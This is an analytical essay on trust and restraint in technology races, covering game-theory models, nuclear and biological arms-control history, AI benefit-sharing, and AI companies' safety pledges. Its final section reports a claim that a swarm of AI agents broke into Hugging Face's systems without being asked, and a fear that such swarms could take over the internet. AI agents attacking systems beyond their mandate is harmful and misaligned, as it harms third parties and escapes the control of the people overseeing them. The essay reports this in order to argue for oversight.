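Suppose the leader is two steps ahead and has just made another discovery. If it immediately shares an older discovery and the laggard stops racing, the leader's payoff is 43.9. If it shares nothing and the race continues, its payoff is 43.1. If it shares the older discovery but the laggard keeps racing, its payoff is only 32.2. The leader would therefore have to be about 93% sure that the laggard would stop for sharing to be the better choice.

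A conditional offer avoids this. The leader promises to start sharing once the laggard has stayed out for one period, and loses nothing if the laggard refuses. The laggard now takes the risk that the leader will use that period to pull ahead and then share nothing. That would leave the laggard with −8.7 instead of the −4.7 it expects from racing at a gap of 2, so it should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 65% likely to be honest. A shorter trial would put less at stake, which is another reason to follow Jervis's advice to break a large transaction into small ones.

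Publishing a model's weights is a gift in this sense, since a laggard can use them whether or not it stops racing. For a conditional trade, Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They do not say how either side would measure a discovery's value, and real advances in AI do not come in equal units. Two governments could easily disagree about whether the gap was 1 or 3, and in the example the size of the gap determines which of them would break the bargain.

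### Why technology can work where money fails

A leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A lump sum does not work without a court to enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments look safer, since the leader can stop them, but the gap between the two grows because the leader keeps making discoveries and shares none of them.

Suppose the laggard will give up for good once it is six steps behind. From then on, the leader has no reason to give it anything in exchange for restraint. A laggard that is five steps behind can see that the leader's next discovery will end the deal, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and ends the deal when the gap reaches five. The laggard then has a reason to leave at four, and so on until neither side would agree to the deal in the first place.

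Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard never falls further behind. After ten years of the bargain, it can resume the race as close to the leader as it was at the start, so the leader still has to keep its word. This partly addresses the power shift problem, the difficulty of binding a leader whose power is growing, but after the breakthrough the laggard can no longer punish the leader.

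Stafford and Trager find cases in which a leader could keep a laggard out of the race with payments but not with technology, and others in which either would work. Technology works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Quick discoveries let a paid laggard easily foresee when the payments will stop, while a distant breakthrough gives a laggard many years of shared technology. The bargain is therefore better made early, before either side thinks the next discovery might decide the race.

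The laggard's continued ability to race is both the arrangement's strength and its main danger. Without that ability, the laggard could not hold the leader to its promise, and the shared discoveries help preserve it.

### What each side can hide

Either side might cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager extend the model to cover both cases, assuming in each that one side cannot monitor the other at all.

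In one extension of the model, the laggard can do hidden research while still receiving the leader's discoveries, and with luck it may reach the breakthrough first. But using much of what it finds would expose it, as would an accident. Hidden research also costs money, while the leader's discoveries are free. For some parameter values the laggard would still cheat, so the leader would never agree to share. For others the laggard does better to stay honest, particularly if the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are likely or severe.

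In the other extension, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so it cannot insist on one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over a discovery on a fixed schedule. In the main example, research succeeds every two and a half periods on average, so the schedule might require one transfer every three periods. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have lost its lead and have nothing left to give. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, and the bargain ends. The bargain can still be worth making if the chance and value of each discovery are moderate and the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon.

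These results come from numerical calculations over a range of values. They show that trade without monitoring is possible, but not that it is likely. Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating. They think a laggard would have trouble hiding a big programme because it would have to hire people and acquire resources. They also argue that a little undetected cheating could help by making the bargain more attractive to a laggard that would otherwise refuse.

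### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest real example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union added this bargain during the negotiations. By the end of 1966 they had agreed that the treaty should forbid the transfer of weapons technology, but other countries, including allies of both, objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The objectors had some leverage, because American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. Article III now required inspections to avoid hampering economic development, and Article IV committed members to "the fullest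 possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

Stafford and Trager think this case fits their model. The countries that might have built a bomb were close enough to doing so to worry the superpowers, but far enough from it to accept help with nuclear energy instead. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

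According to Stafford and Trager, the historian Dane Swango disputes this reading. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping countries that signed the treaty and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that did not. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was necessary to win over the other countries, whatever the United States intended. That is a fair answer about how the treaty passed, but if a country could get the technology without signing, the arrangement was closer to a gift than to the bargain in their model.

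Civilian nuclear assistance became more conditional after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which made the risks of such assistance much better known. Most major suppliers then began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose 2020 study Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of receiving nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

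Other studies they cite are less encouraging. Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann, both writing in 2009, found evidence that countries that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This may be partly because governments that already wanted a bomb sought civilian help as a first step. But nuclear knowledge has both civilian and military uses, so assistance can help a country build a bomb sooner even if it began with peaceful aims. Fuhrmann also found that countries that had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty may have restrained them, but countries with no interest in the bomb also had less reason to stay out.

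The findings are compatible, because nuclear assistance may have made weapons easier to build while the treaty's conditions gave governments a reason not to build them. If so, a leader that shares technology without conditions helps others develop dangerous capabilities and gives them little reason to hold back.

It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success comes from the trade. Many countries that could have built a bomb had an American or Soviet ally to protect them. Sanctions also made weapons programmes more expensive. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep nuclear weapons, but they do not try to separate its effect from those of alliances and sanctions.

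The treaty was a bargain between the leading rivals and smaller powers. The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal and helped write the treaty, so the United States was not using it to hold back its main rival. The treaty is therefore a stronger precedent for a trade between the leading AI states and countries that might otherwise enter the race than for one between the United States and China.

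The bomb also already existed, so the countries that signed were not giving up a chance to be first. The nuclear powers promised to disarm but set no deadline. A laggard asked to accept a similar promise about AI could point out that the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century later.

### When it is safer for a laggard to catch up

The bargain keeps the gap constant, but many other ways of sharing technology would narrow it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary working paper, examines whether a race becomes safer or more dangerous when the laggard catches up.

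In their model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and may move up a level after each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state understands the technology completely and cannot cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them and is always less than 1.

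A simplified example shows why a laggard might take a dangerous gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 29% chance of winning, an 11% chance of disaster and a 60% chance that nothing happens and it loses later. If enmity is 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying is worth −0.23, so it waits. If enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying is worth −0.41, so it gambles. But if its technology were so crude that it had only a 4% chance of winning, deploying would be worth about −0.54, and even the more hostile laggard would wait.

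Suppose the leader helps the laggard catch up. A laggard that was about to gamble can now deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, perhaps cutting the chance of disaster from 11% to 1%. But a laggard that had been waiting may decide to deploy because it finally has something good enough to use, which would raise the danger.

Sharing that narrows the gap is therefore safest with a rival that is both hostile and nearly capable, which is the rival a leader would least like to help. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when both teams knew each other's capability, a close race was always more dangerous than an uneven one. In the newer model, states learn to use a given capability more safely as their knowledge grows, so a laggard that catches up has less need to cut corners on safety.

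Stafford and colleagues also qualify the advice that safety methods are the easiest thing to share. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the states start one level apart. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a disaster risk above about 20% each time a state deploys it, both states avoid that version until one has fully mastered the technology. If better safety methods cut that risk to just under 17%, both deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Only much larger safety improvements would bring it back down.

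This problem is less serious when enmity is high, because hostile states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, and any improvement then makes them safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially. The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers, and the paper reports the safest outcome the players could reach in each case, which real states might not reach. Still, the paper finds that higher enmity never makes the race safer. A leader that doesn't know how its technology would affect a rival's choices can therefore be more confident about reducing hostility than about sharing the technology.

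### Sharing the proceeds

A leader can try to reduce hostility by sharing the income from its technology, so that others have less to fear from its success. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) review several ways to do this in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They argue that if leading AI states credibly promised other countries a share of their wealth and useful technology, those countries might gain more from accepting than from entering a risky race.

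Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2019. Under it, an AI company would promise to donate a meaningful part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. The company would make the promise before it had any such profits, when the sacrifice still seemed remote and the promise would bring good publicity right away.

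The timing makes the promise easy to give, but it also makes the promise weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that expected to break it could sign just as easily. If the windfall arrived, the money at stake could be worth far more to the company than its reputation, so the power shift problem fully applies. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to pay if the commitment were legally binding from the start. But the contract would not bind the company's government, which could tax the profits or seize the company before it paid.

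OpenAI's original structure was similar in spirit. It capped what investors could earn and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, press reports said the company planned to abandon this model to attract investors. According to Dennis and colleagues, no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

Even a reliable Windfall Clause would not be a trade. If a company promised to share its windfall with all of humanity, people in a rival country would receive their share whether or not their government raced. The promise could make losing less frightening, but it would give the rival no extra reason to stop racing.

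Governments could attach conditions more easily. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on AI governance, proposes that the United States offer money or monitored access to advanced private models to secure international agreements. Access appeals to the leader because it can let another country use a system over the internet without handing the system over, and can cut that country off if it breaks the agreement.

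The same feature makes the offer less attractive to the laggard. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its commitments after other countries had come to rely on them, leaving those countries more vulnerable than before. A laggard that has closed its own laboratories and depends on foreign systems has few ways to punish a leader that withdraws them. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, by contrast, the laggard can still threaten to race because its knowledge keeps growing.

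Voters in the leading country may object too. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid in 2023. Sharing AI wealth with a strategic rival would be harder to defend than ordinary aid. Many proposals are also meant mainly to help countries that are not competing to build advanced AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), for example, focuses on the billions of people who may be left without meaningful access to the technology. Helping them may be a better reason to share than ending a race, but it requires sharing with different recipients on different terms.

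### Letting rivals buy shares

Bostrom (2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*) proposes that the leader let its rivals buy part of the company that builds AGI. Private investors and governments around the world could own shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Shareholders would receive part of the profits and some say in how the company used its technology. In one version, anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes.

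People already understand shares and courts already protect them, which is an advantage over a special fund or treaty. Wealthy and powerful people in several countries would also have a personal interest in protecting the company. Bostrom contrasts this with an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership.

But owning shares does not require a country to stop racing. This example uses the payoffs from the first section and assumes that the leader will race whatever the laggard does. A laggard that owns 20% of the leader and holds back gets a fifth of the leader's 12, or 2.4. If it races as well, it gets 4 from its own programme and a fifth of the leader's 4, a total of 4.8. The laggard would have to own half of the leader for holding back to be equally attractive. If it lost its shares by racing, a third would be enough, but that is still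 far above Bostrom's suggested limit.

Bostrom accepts that shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. Those rivals might expect the United States to restrict exports of the most capable systems for military reasons, and dividends would be poor compensation for falling behind in defence. He hopes ownership would make their efforts somewhat less urgent. He thinks even great powers might slow down and rely on the company they partly owned if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. He says he does not propose the model with very high conviction, and presents it partly so people can compare it with other options.

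The commitment problem here is expropriation. An American government could let foreigners invest for years and then nationalise the company, force them to sell or tax away their profits once AGI arrived. The temptation to do so would grow with the company's value.

Bostrom suggests several protections, from public pledges to treaties. The company could keep some of its data centres and models abroad, where the United States could not easily seize them. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval. No single country could shut them down, but two thirds of the group could if the United States broke its promises.

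The keys would address the weakness of cash and access by giving foreign investors a way to punish the leader that did not depend on racing. They would also require a large concession from the United States, which would have to let a group of foreign governments, possibly including some that still had their own AGI projects, switch off some of its most important computers.

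## What a defector can take, and how to limit the loss

When a leader shares or holds back, its rival may take what it offers and keep racing. This happened to the United States with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would end its offensive programme, without asking any other country to do the same. By the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities.

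*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the Soviet government first opposed Britain's proposed treaty banning biological weapons, then agreed in 1971 to negotiate. At the end of that year, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was in breach of it from the day it took effect in 1975.

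The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It had 40 to 50 facilities, some in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

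### What Soviet leaders believed

Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans were cheating too, and the FBI and the US Army had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 they fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

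Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and concluded that the false messages did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He and Raymond Zilinskas had given the messages a larger role in an earlier history. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they argued that the Soviets appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so. Both could be true, since a false belief can enlarge a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. The Central Committee papers Leitenberg obtained do not settle the matter, because they date from 1986 to 1992.

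Fear is a poor explanation for the Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole. The Soviet Union began it in 1928, when no other country had one, and Soviet intelligence never located the supposed secret American work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) instead emphasises new biotechnology, which Soviet scientists hoped to use to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. A small group of senior scientists, officers and weapons-industry officials kept the programme going.

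Mikhail Gorbachev is hard to classify as either a security-seeker or an exploiter. He withdrew tank divisions from Eastern Europe, but he also knew about the biological programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. American and British officials pressed him or his foreign minister to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. His military habitually lied to him about it, and he was losing control of the country. A leader can sincerely want restraint and still be unable, or too weak politically, to impose it on part of his own government.

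### What the United States lost

Nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was complying. The British draft of the treaty had banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Western governments got their best evidence in October 1989, almost 18 years after the Central Committee's decision, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory fled to Britain. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* adds that the programme's full scale became known only after senior scientists fled in 1989 and 1992.

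Even so, the United States lost little by giving up its own biological weapons. It still had its nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. Soviet delivery systems could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. The Soviet weapons mainly threatened Europe, the NATO forces there, and China. America's allies therefore bore much of the risk of an American decision, although keeping the American weapons would have done little to protect them.

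People who still consider the decision sound can also point out that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet scientists had learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and apparently from technical details of American bomblets that the Defense Department carelessly published. If the United States had kept developing such weapons, it would probably have given the Soviets more to copy. The mistake was to assume that the treaty had ended the Soviet programme.

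### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear test moratorium was riskier for the United States, because it covered weapons the country depended on. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could verify a halt. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to carry out final tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

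The negotiators never agreed on how inspection would work, so each country trusted the others not to test. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. It broke that promise on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months.

The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) lists several Soviet motives, including pressure from the military, which wanted tests mainly for missile defence, and a wish to intimidate the West over Berlin. The Soviets had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. When this had not happened by July or August, they had to decide for themselves. They had been preparing test sites for many months in case they needed them. Both an exploiter and a security-seeker that expected its rival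 to resume would have done this.

The moratorium had reduced the United States' lead. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said at a meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* that the Soviets seemed to have caught up in some areas of thermonuclear weapons and perhaps moved ahead. Their designers had worked hard since 1958, while the Americans had learned about as much as they could from their last tests. But in October 1961, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that the United States would still have the advantage if atmospheric testing stopped that day. He was more worried about a repeat 12 to 18 months later.

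Some officials who described the damage wanted to resume testing, so they had reason to emphasize the damage. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, was not fully convinced. When Seaborg wrote to Kennedy that large underground tests might not be feasible, Bundy noted in the margin, "Of course it can be done."

Both cases ended in betrayal, but the leader survived comfortably each time. A leader considering such a risk again needs to know how likely a good response must be to justify it.

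### The odds a first move needs

Suppose two developers are racing and the leader is considering restraint. In the payoff table from the first section, the leader gets 10 if both show restraint, 0 if it shows restraint but the laggard keeps racing, and 4 if both keep racing. If *q* is the probability that the laggard matches the leader's restraint, the leader's expected payoff from restraint is 10*q*, which exceeds the 4 from racing when *q* is above 40%.

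This 40% threshold is lower than the two thirds needed when both sides choose at once, because here the laggard will keep racing unless the leader moves first. The threshold depends heavily on how bad betrayal would be. If the leader would notice in time to recover most of its position and end up with 3 instead of 0, it needs only a (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), or 14%, chance that the laggard will reciprocate. If betrayal would leave the leader at −10, because the laggard would use its victory to dominate everyone, it needs a 70% chance. If both sides expect racing to end badly and score it at 1, with betrayal still at 0, a 10% chance is enough.

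Nixon's renunciation risked little. If being cheated left the United States at 3.5 on this scale, the decision needed only about an 8% chance that the Soviet Union would reciprocate to be worthwhile. By that standard, it may have been right even though the Soviet Union cheated.

More rivals make the odds worse. If five laggards must all hold back and each decides independently, the chance that they all do is *q*⁵. For that to exceed 40%, each must be more than about 83% likely to respond. But real rivals watch one another, and if four of them would copy the fifth, the leader again needs only a 40% chance of a response. The leader can also ignore any laggard too far behind to catch up while the others hold back.

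### Paying in instalments

The leader can start with a step that risks only a tenth as much, so that it loses 0.4 instead of 4 if the laggard does not respond. If the laggard responds, it reveals that it is a security-seeker, and the leader can go on to full restraint and gain 6, the difference between 10 and 4. The step is worth taking if 6*q* is greater than 0.4(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above 0.4/6.4, or about 6%. Even with five independent laggards, each would need to be only about 57% likely to respond.

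The weakness of this calculation is that an exploiter can imitate cooperation until the last and largest step. Suppose all security-seekers and half of all exploiters reciprocate the first step, but those exploiters race when the leader moves to full restraint. The leader now loses 4 to each imitator and 0.4 to each exploiter that refuses at once, so it should start only if it thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the laggard is a security-seeker. If every exploiter imitates, the leader learns nothing from the small step and the threshold returns to 40%.

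The best remedy is to avoid a large last step. If the leader takes ten equal steps and waits for a reply to each, an exploiter that drops out at the tenth gains only a tenth of the full stake, and it has already held back nine times. Osgood's advice to take larger steps as the rival reciprocates is riskier in this respect, because an exploiter can gain more by waiting to defect.

A defector that imitates cooperation is harmless only if it really holds back while it does so. The Soviet Union may well have kept its promise not to test nuclear weapons for almost three years, although the CIA could not rule out secret tests. But Soviet designers kept working the whole time, so the country could take a large step forward as soon as it stopped cooperating. With some technologies, restraint also cannot be offered in small steps, for example when a developer thinks the next system will decide the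 race.

### How a leader spends its lead

A lead is easiest to measure as the number of months the laggard would need, at full speed, to reach the leader's present position. If the leader slows to a fraction *v* of full speed while the laggard secretly races, then each month the laggard completes a full month's work and the leader completes only *v* of one. The lead therefore shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month until the leader has detected the cheating and returned to full speed.

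Take a leader that is 12 months ahead and needs two months to return to full speed after it discovers a betrayal.

| Leader's speed | Lead lost each month | Lead left if it finds out after 6 months | Lead left if it finds out after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 0.25 months | 10 months | 8.5 months |
| Half | 0.5 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Complete pause | 1 month | 4 months | None: it is 2 months behind |

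The leader should not plan to use up its whole 12-month lead. If it will need four months at the end to test its most powerful system, it has only eight to spare. At half speed it would use these up in 16 months, so it has to detect cheating within 14. During a complete pause it has to detect cheating within six. If it can finish part of the final testing during the slowdown, it has more time to detect cheating.

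Publishing a method that saves the laggard three months of work shortens the lead by three months at once. If the method also makes the laggard's research 10% faster, the lead keeps shrinking by a tenth of a month every month, even after the leader has returned to full speed.

These calculations are only as accurate as the leader's estimate of its lead. General Groves was still dismissing the Soviet atomic programme in 1948, a year before its first test. A leader would be wise to assume its lead is shorter than it thinks, and to set a date in advance for deciding whether the laggard has responded.

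### What the leader can take back

A leader can end a pause, but it cannot recall information.

| What the leader gives | What it can take back | What a defector keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | Its restraint, by speeding up again | The months it gained |
| Access to a model that runs on the leader's computers | The access | Anything it learned or copied while using the model |
| Published methods | Nothing | The methods and whatever it builds with them |
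| Released weights | Nothing | The model itself |

Even a pause is harder to reverse than it looks. In a speech the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the United States could not just keep its laboratories ready in case the Soviets broke another moratorium, because top scientists would not go on preparing an experiment that might never take place. He said his government had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution".

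The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but it did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. Part of this delay was deliberate, because Kennedy wanted to review the need for the tests, but McNamara thought the Pentagon should have asked six or eight months earlier for authority to prepare. An AI company that paused might also be slow to restart. It would still have its computers, but its best researchers might have left for a company that was still building.

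Visible preparations can also undermine the restraint they are meant to protect. Seaborg warned that other countries would find out if the United States began preparing tests, and would see this as equivalent to resuming them. He then considered amending the draft test ban to forbid preparations, but his colleagues could not see how to do so. When one of them suggested that the United States prepare as well, Bundy thought it would be difficult to get ready for something the country had promised by treaty not to do.

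### Third parties and thieves

Even if the laggard keeps its promise, the leader is still exposed to developers that made none. France was not part of the moratorium and tested in the Sahara while it lasted. In October 1961 Moscow Radio claimed that the United States had been collecting nuclear information from France, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*. Moscow had broken its promise and had an obvious interest in an excuse, but a security-seeker could have had the same worry, since it could not know what allies told each other in private. Leaders that promise restraint therefore need to say whether the promise covers their allies and suppliers.

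Third parties also limit how long restraint can last. Suppose the leader and the laggard both pause, and a third developer is 10 months behind the leader and racing. If the leader wants to keep a four-month lead, the pause can last only six months unless the third developer joins it. The United States and the Soviet Union had more time under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. France and China ignored the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years, but both were so far behind that the superpowers could keep to it anyway.

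Theft can use up a lead faster than any pause. If a leader is 12 months ahead and a laggard gets a stolen copy of its best model, the laggard may catch up overnight. Holding a finished model back for six months of testing also gives thieves six more months to steal it while it is still the most advanced. Delaying release is therefore much riskier without good security. But a leader loses little by openly sharing what spies have probably already taken, as Klaus Fuchs had taken secrets of the atomic bomb.

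### The opposite mistake

Racing against a rival that would have stopped is also a mistake. In the payoff table, a leader loses 4 by trusting a defector and 6 by racing against a laggard that would have matched its restraint. The second mistake is worse with these numbers, though it would not be if betrayal meant permanent defeat.

Misplaced suspicion is also much harder to notice than misplaced trust. When the Soviets resumed nuclear testing in 1961, Kennedy learned at once that he had trusted them too much. If he had resumed testing that spring and the Soviets had followed, officials would have taken the Soviet tests as proof that he was right, even if the Soviets would otherwise have waited. Governments and companies therefore have vivid examples of misplaced trust and hardly any of misplaced suspicion. The fear of being exploited is reasonable, since people in Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment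 did exploit partners who always cooperated. But a leader that learns only from betrayals will come to race too readily.

A leader can also cause this mistake by making its restraint hard to believe. The American messages about a secret biological programme were an extreme example, since part of the government was paying a double agent to discredit a concession the president had sincerely made.

### Which safeguards are worth most

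A margin of safety protected the United States in both cases. It had nuclear weapons when the Soviets broke the ban on biological weapons, and it was ahead in nuclear weapons when they resumed testing. Such a margin protects even against undetected cheating, as long as the cheating does not go on for too long. But a developer that is barely ahead has little margin. In 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause and now makes pausing depend on having a significant lead. This is prudent for one company, but if every leading developer adopts the same rule, none of them will pause when the race is close.

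Verification protects the reserve by shortening the time a defector has to cheat, and it need not be perfect to do so. The United States once wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, enough to examine about a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. If inspectors picked tremors at random and could always recognise a nuclear test, a country that held five secret tests would have a 67% chance of being caught. With the three inspections the Soviets usually offered, the chance would be about 14%. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, but conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one.

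A rival that refuses inspectors may be hiding weakness rather than planning to cheat. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A rival that is behind in a technology race may refuse for the same reason, unless inspectors can check its conduct without revealing how far behind it is.

Limits on sharing are the easiest safeguard to adopt, because they do not depend on the rival's honesty. A leader can offer access before it publishes methods, and publish safety methods first. But a leader that risks nothing proves little about its intentions, so it eventually has to offer something a defector could use.

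After 1961 Kennedy relied on several of these safeguards at once. He ruled out further uninspected moratoriums, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government improve its monitoring and meet their terms on further testing. Underground tests then became routine, which kept the laboratories busy and ready in case the Soviets cheated.

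## AI companies' one-sided commitments, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have also made one-sided promises without a treaty. Each promise can be judged by what the company gave up, who could check that it was kept, who matched it, and whether the race slowed.

### Early promises

OpenAI made the most generous of these commitments in its charter of April 2018. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A careful leader that believed this promise could take its time over the final tests without worrying that OpenAI would try to overtake it.

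OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise in 2018, when nobody was near AGI. The promise also left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to qualify, so outsiders would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it. No major rival made the same promise. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, seems like the sort of project the charter describes, but the two companies compete fiercely. OpenAI could reply that it is at least level with Anthropic, so the promise does not yet apply.

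Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of danger for AI models and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. This commitment was more specific than OpenAI's charter because it covered Anthropic's own conduct and depended on tests that Anthropic could run.

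By February 2025, Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also had safety policies, according to METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's example was not the only reason, since many of these companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. Supporters hoped that legislators would find it easier to require a safeguard once enough companies had adopted it voluntarily. But each company wrote its own thresholds and ran most of its own tests, and the policies did not visibly slow any of them.

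Outsiders could check some of this work but could not enforce anything. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it, but this conclusion was not binding on Anthropic.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

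In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and no longer promised to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Futurism, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". No law held competitors to Anthropic's rules, and a company that paused would soon be doing its safety research on outdated models.

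Roussel and colleagues call this scenario subversion, and a company with several close rivals can reasonably worry about it. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. A pledge to pause matters only when a company would lose a lot by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that time approached.

OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' commitments therefore came to include this kind of exception.

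By withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic gave rivals a reason to doubt its next one. In the company's defence, making a promise it would break under pressure could do more harm than honestly refusing to make one, because others might rely on the promise.

Both companies then asked for outside help. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier AI development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. A few days earlier, Anthropic had called for the option to pause.

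### The pledge of 12 September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

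Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could verify safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that companies need not take the steps strictly in order.

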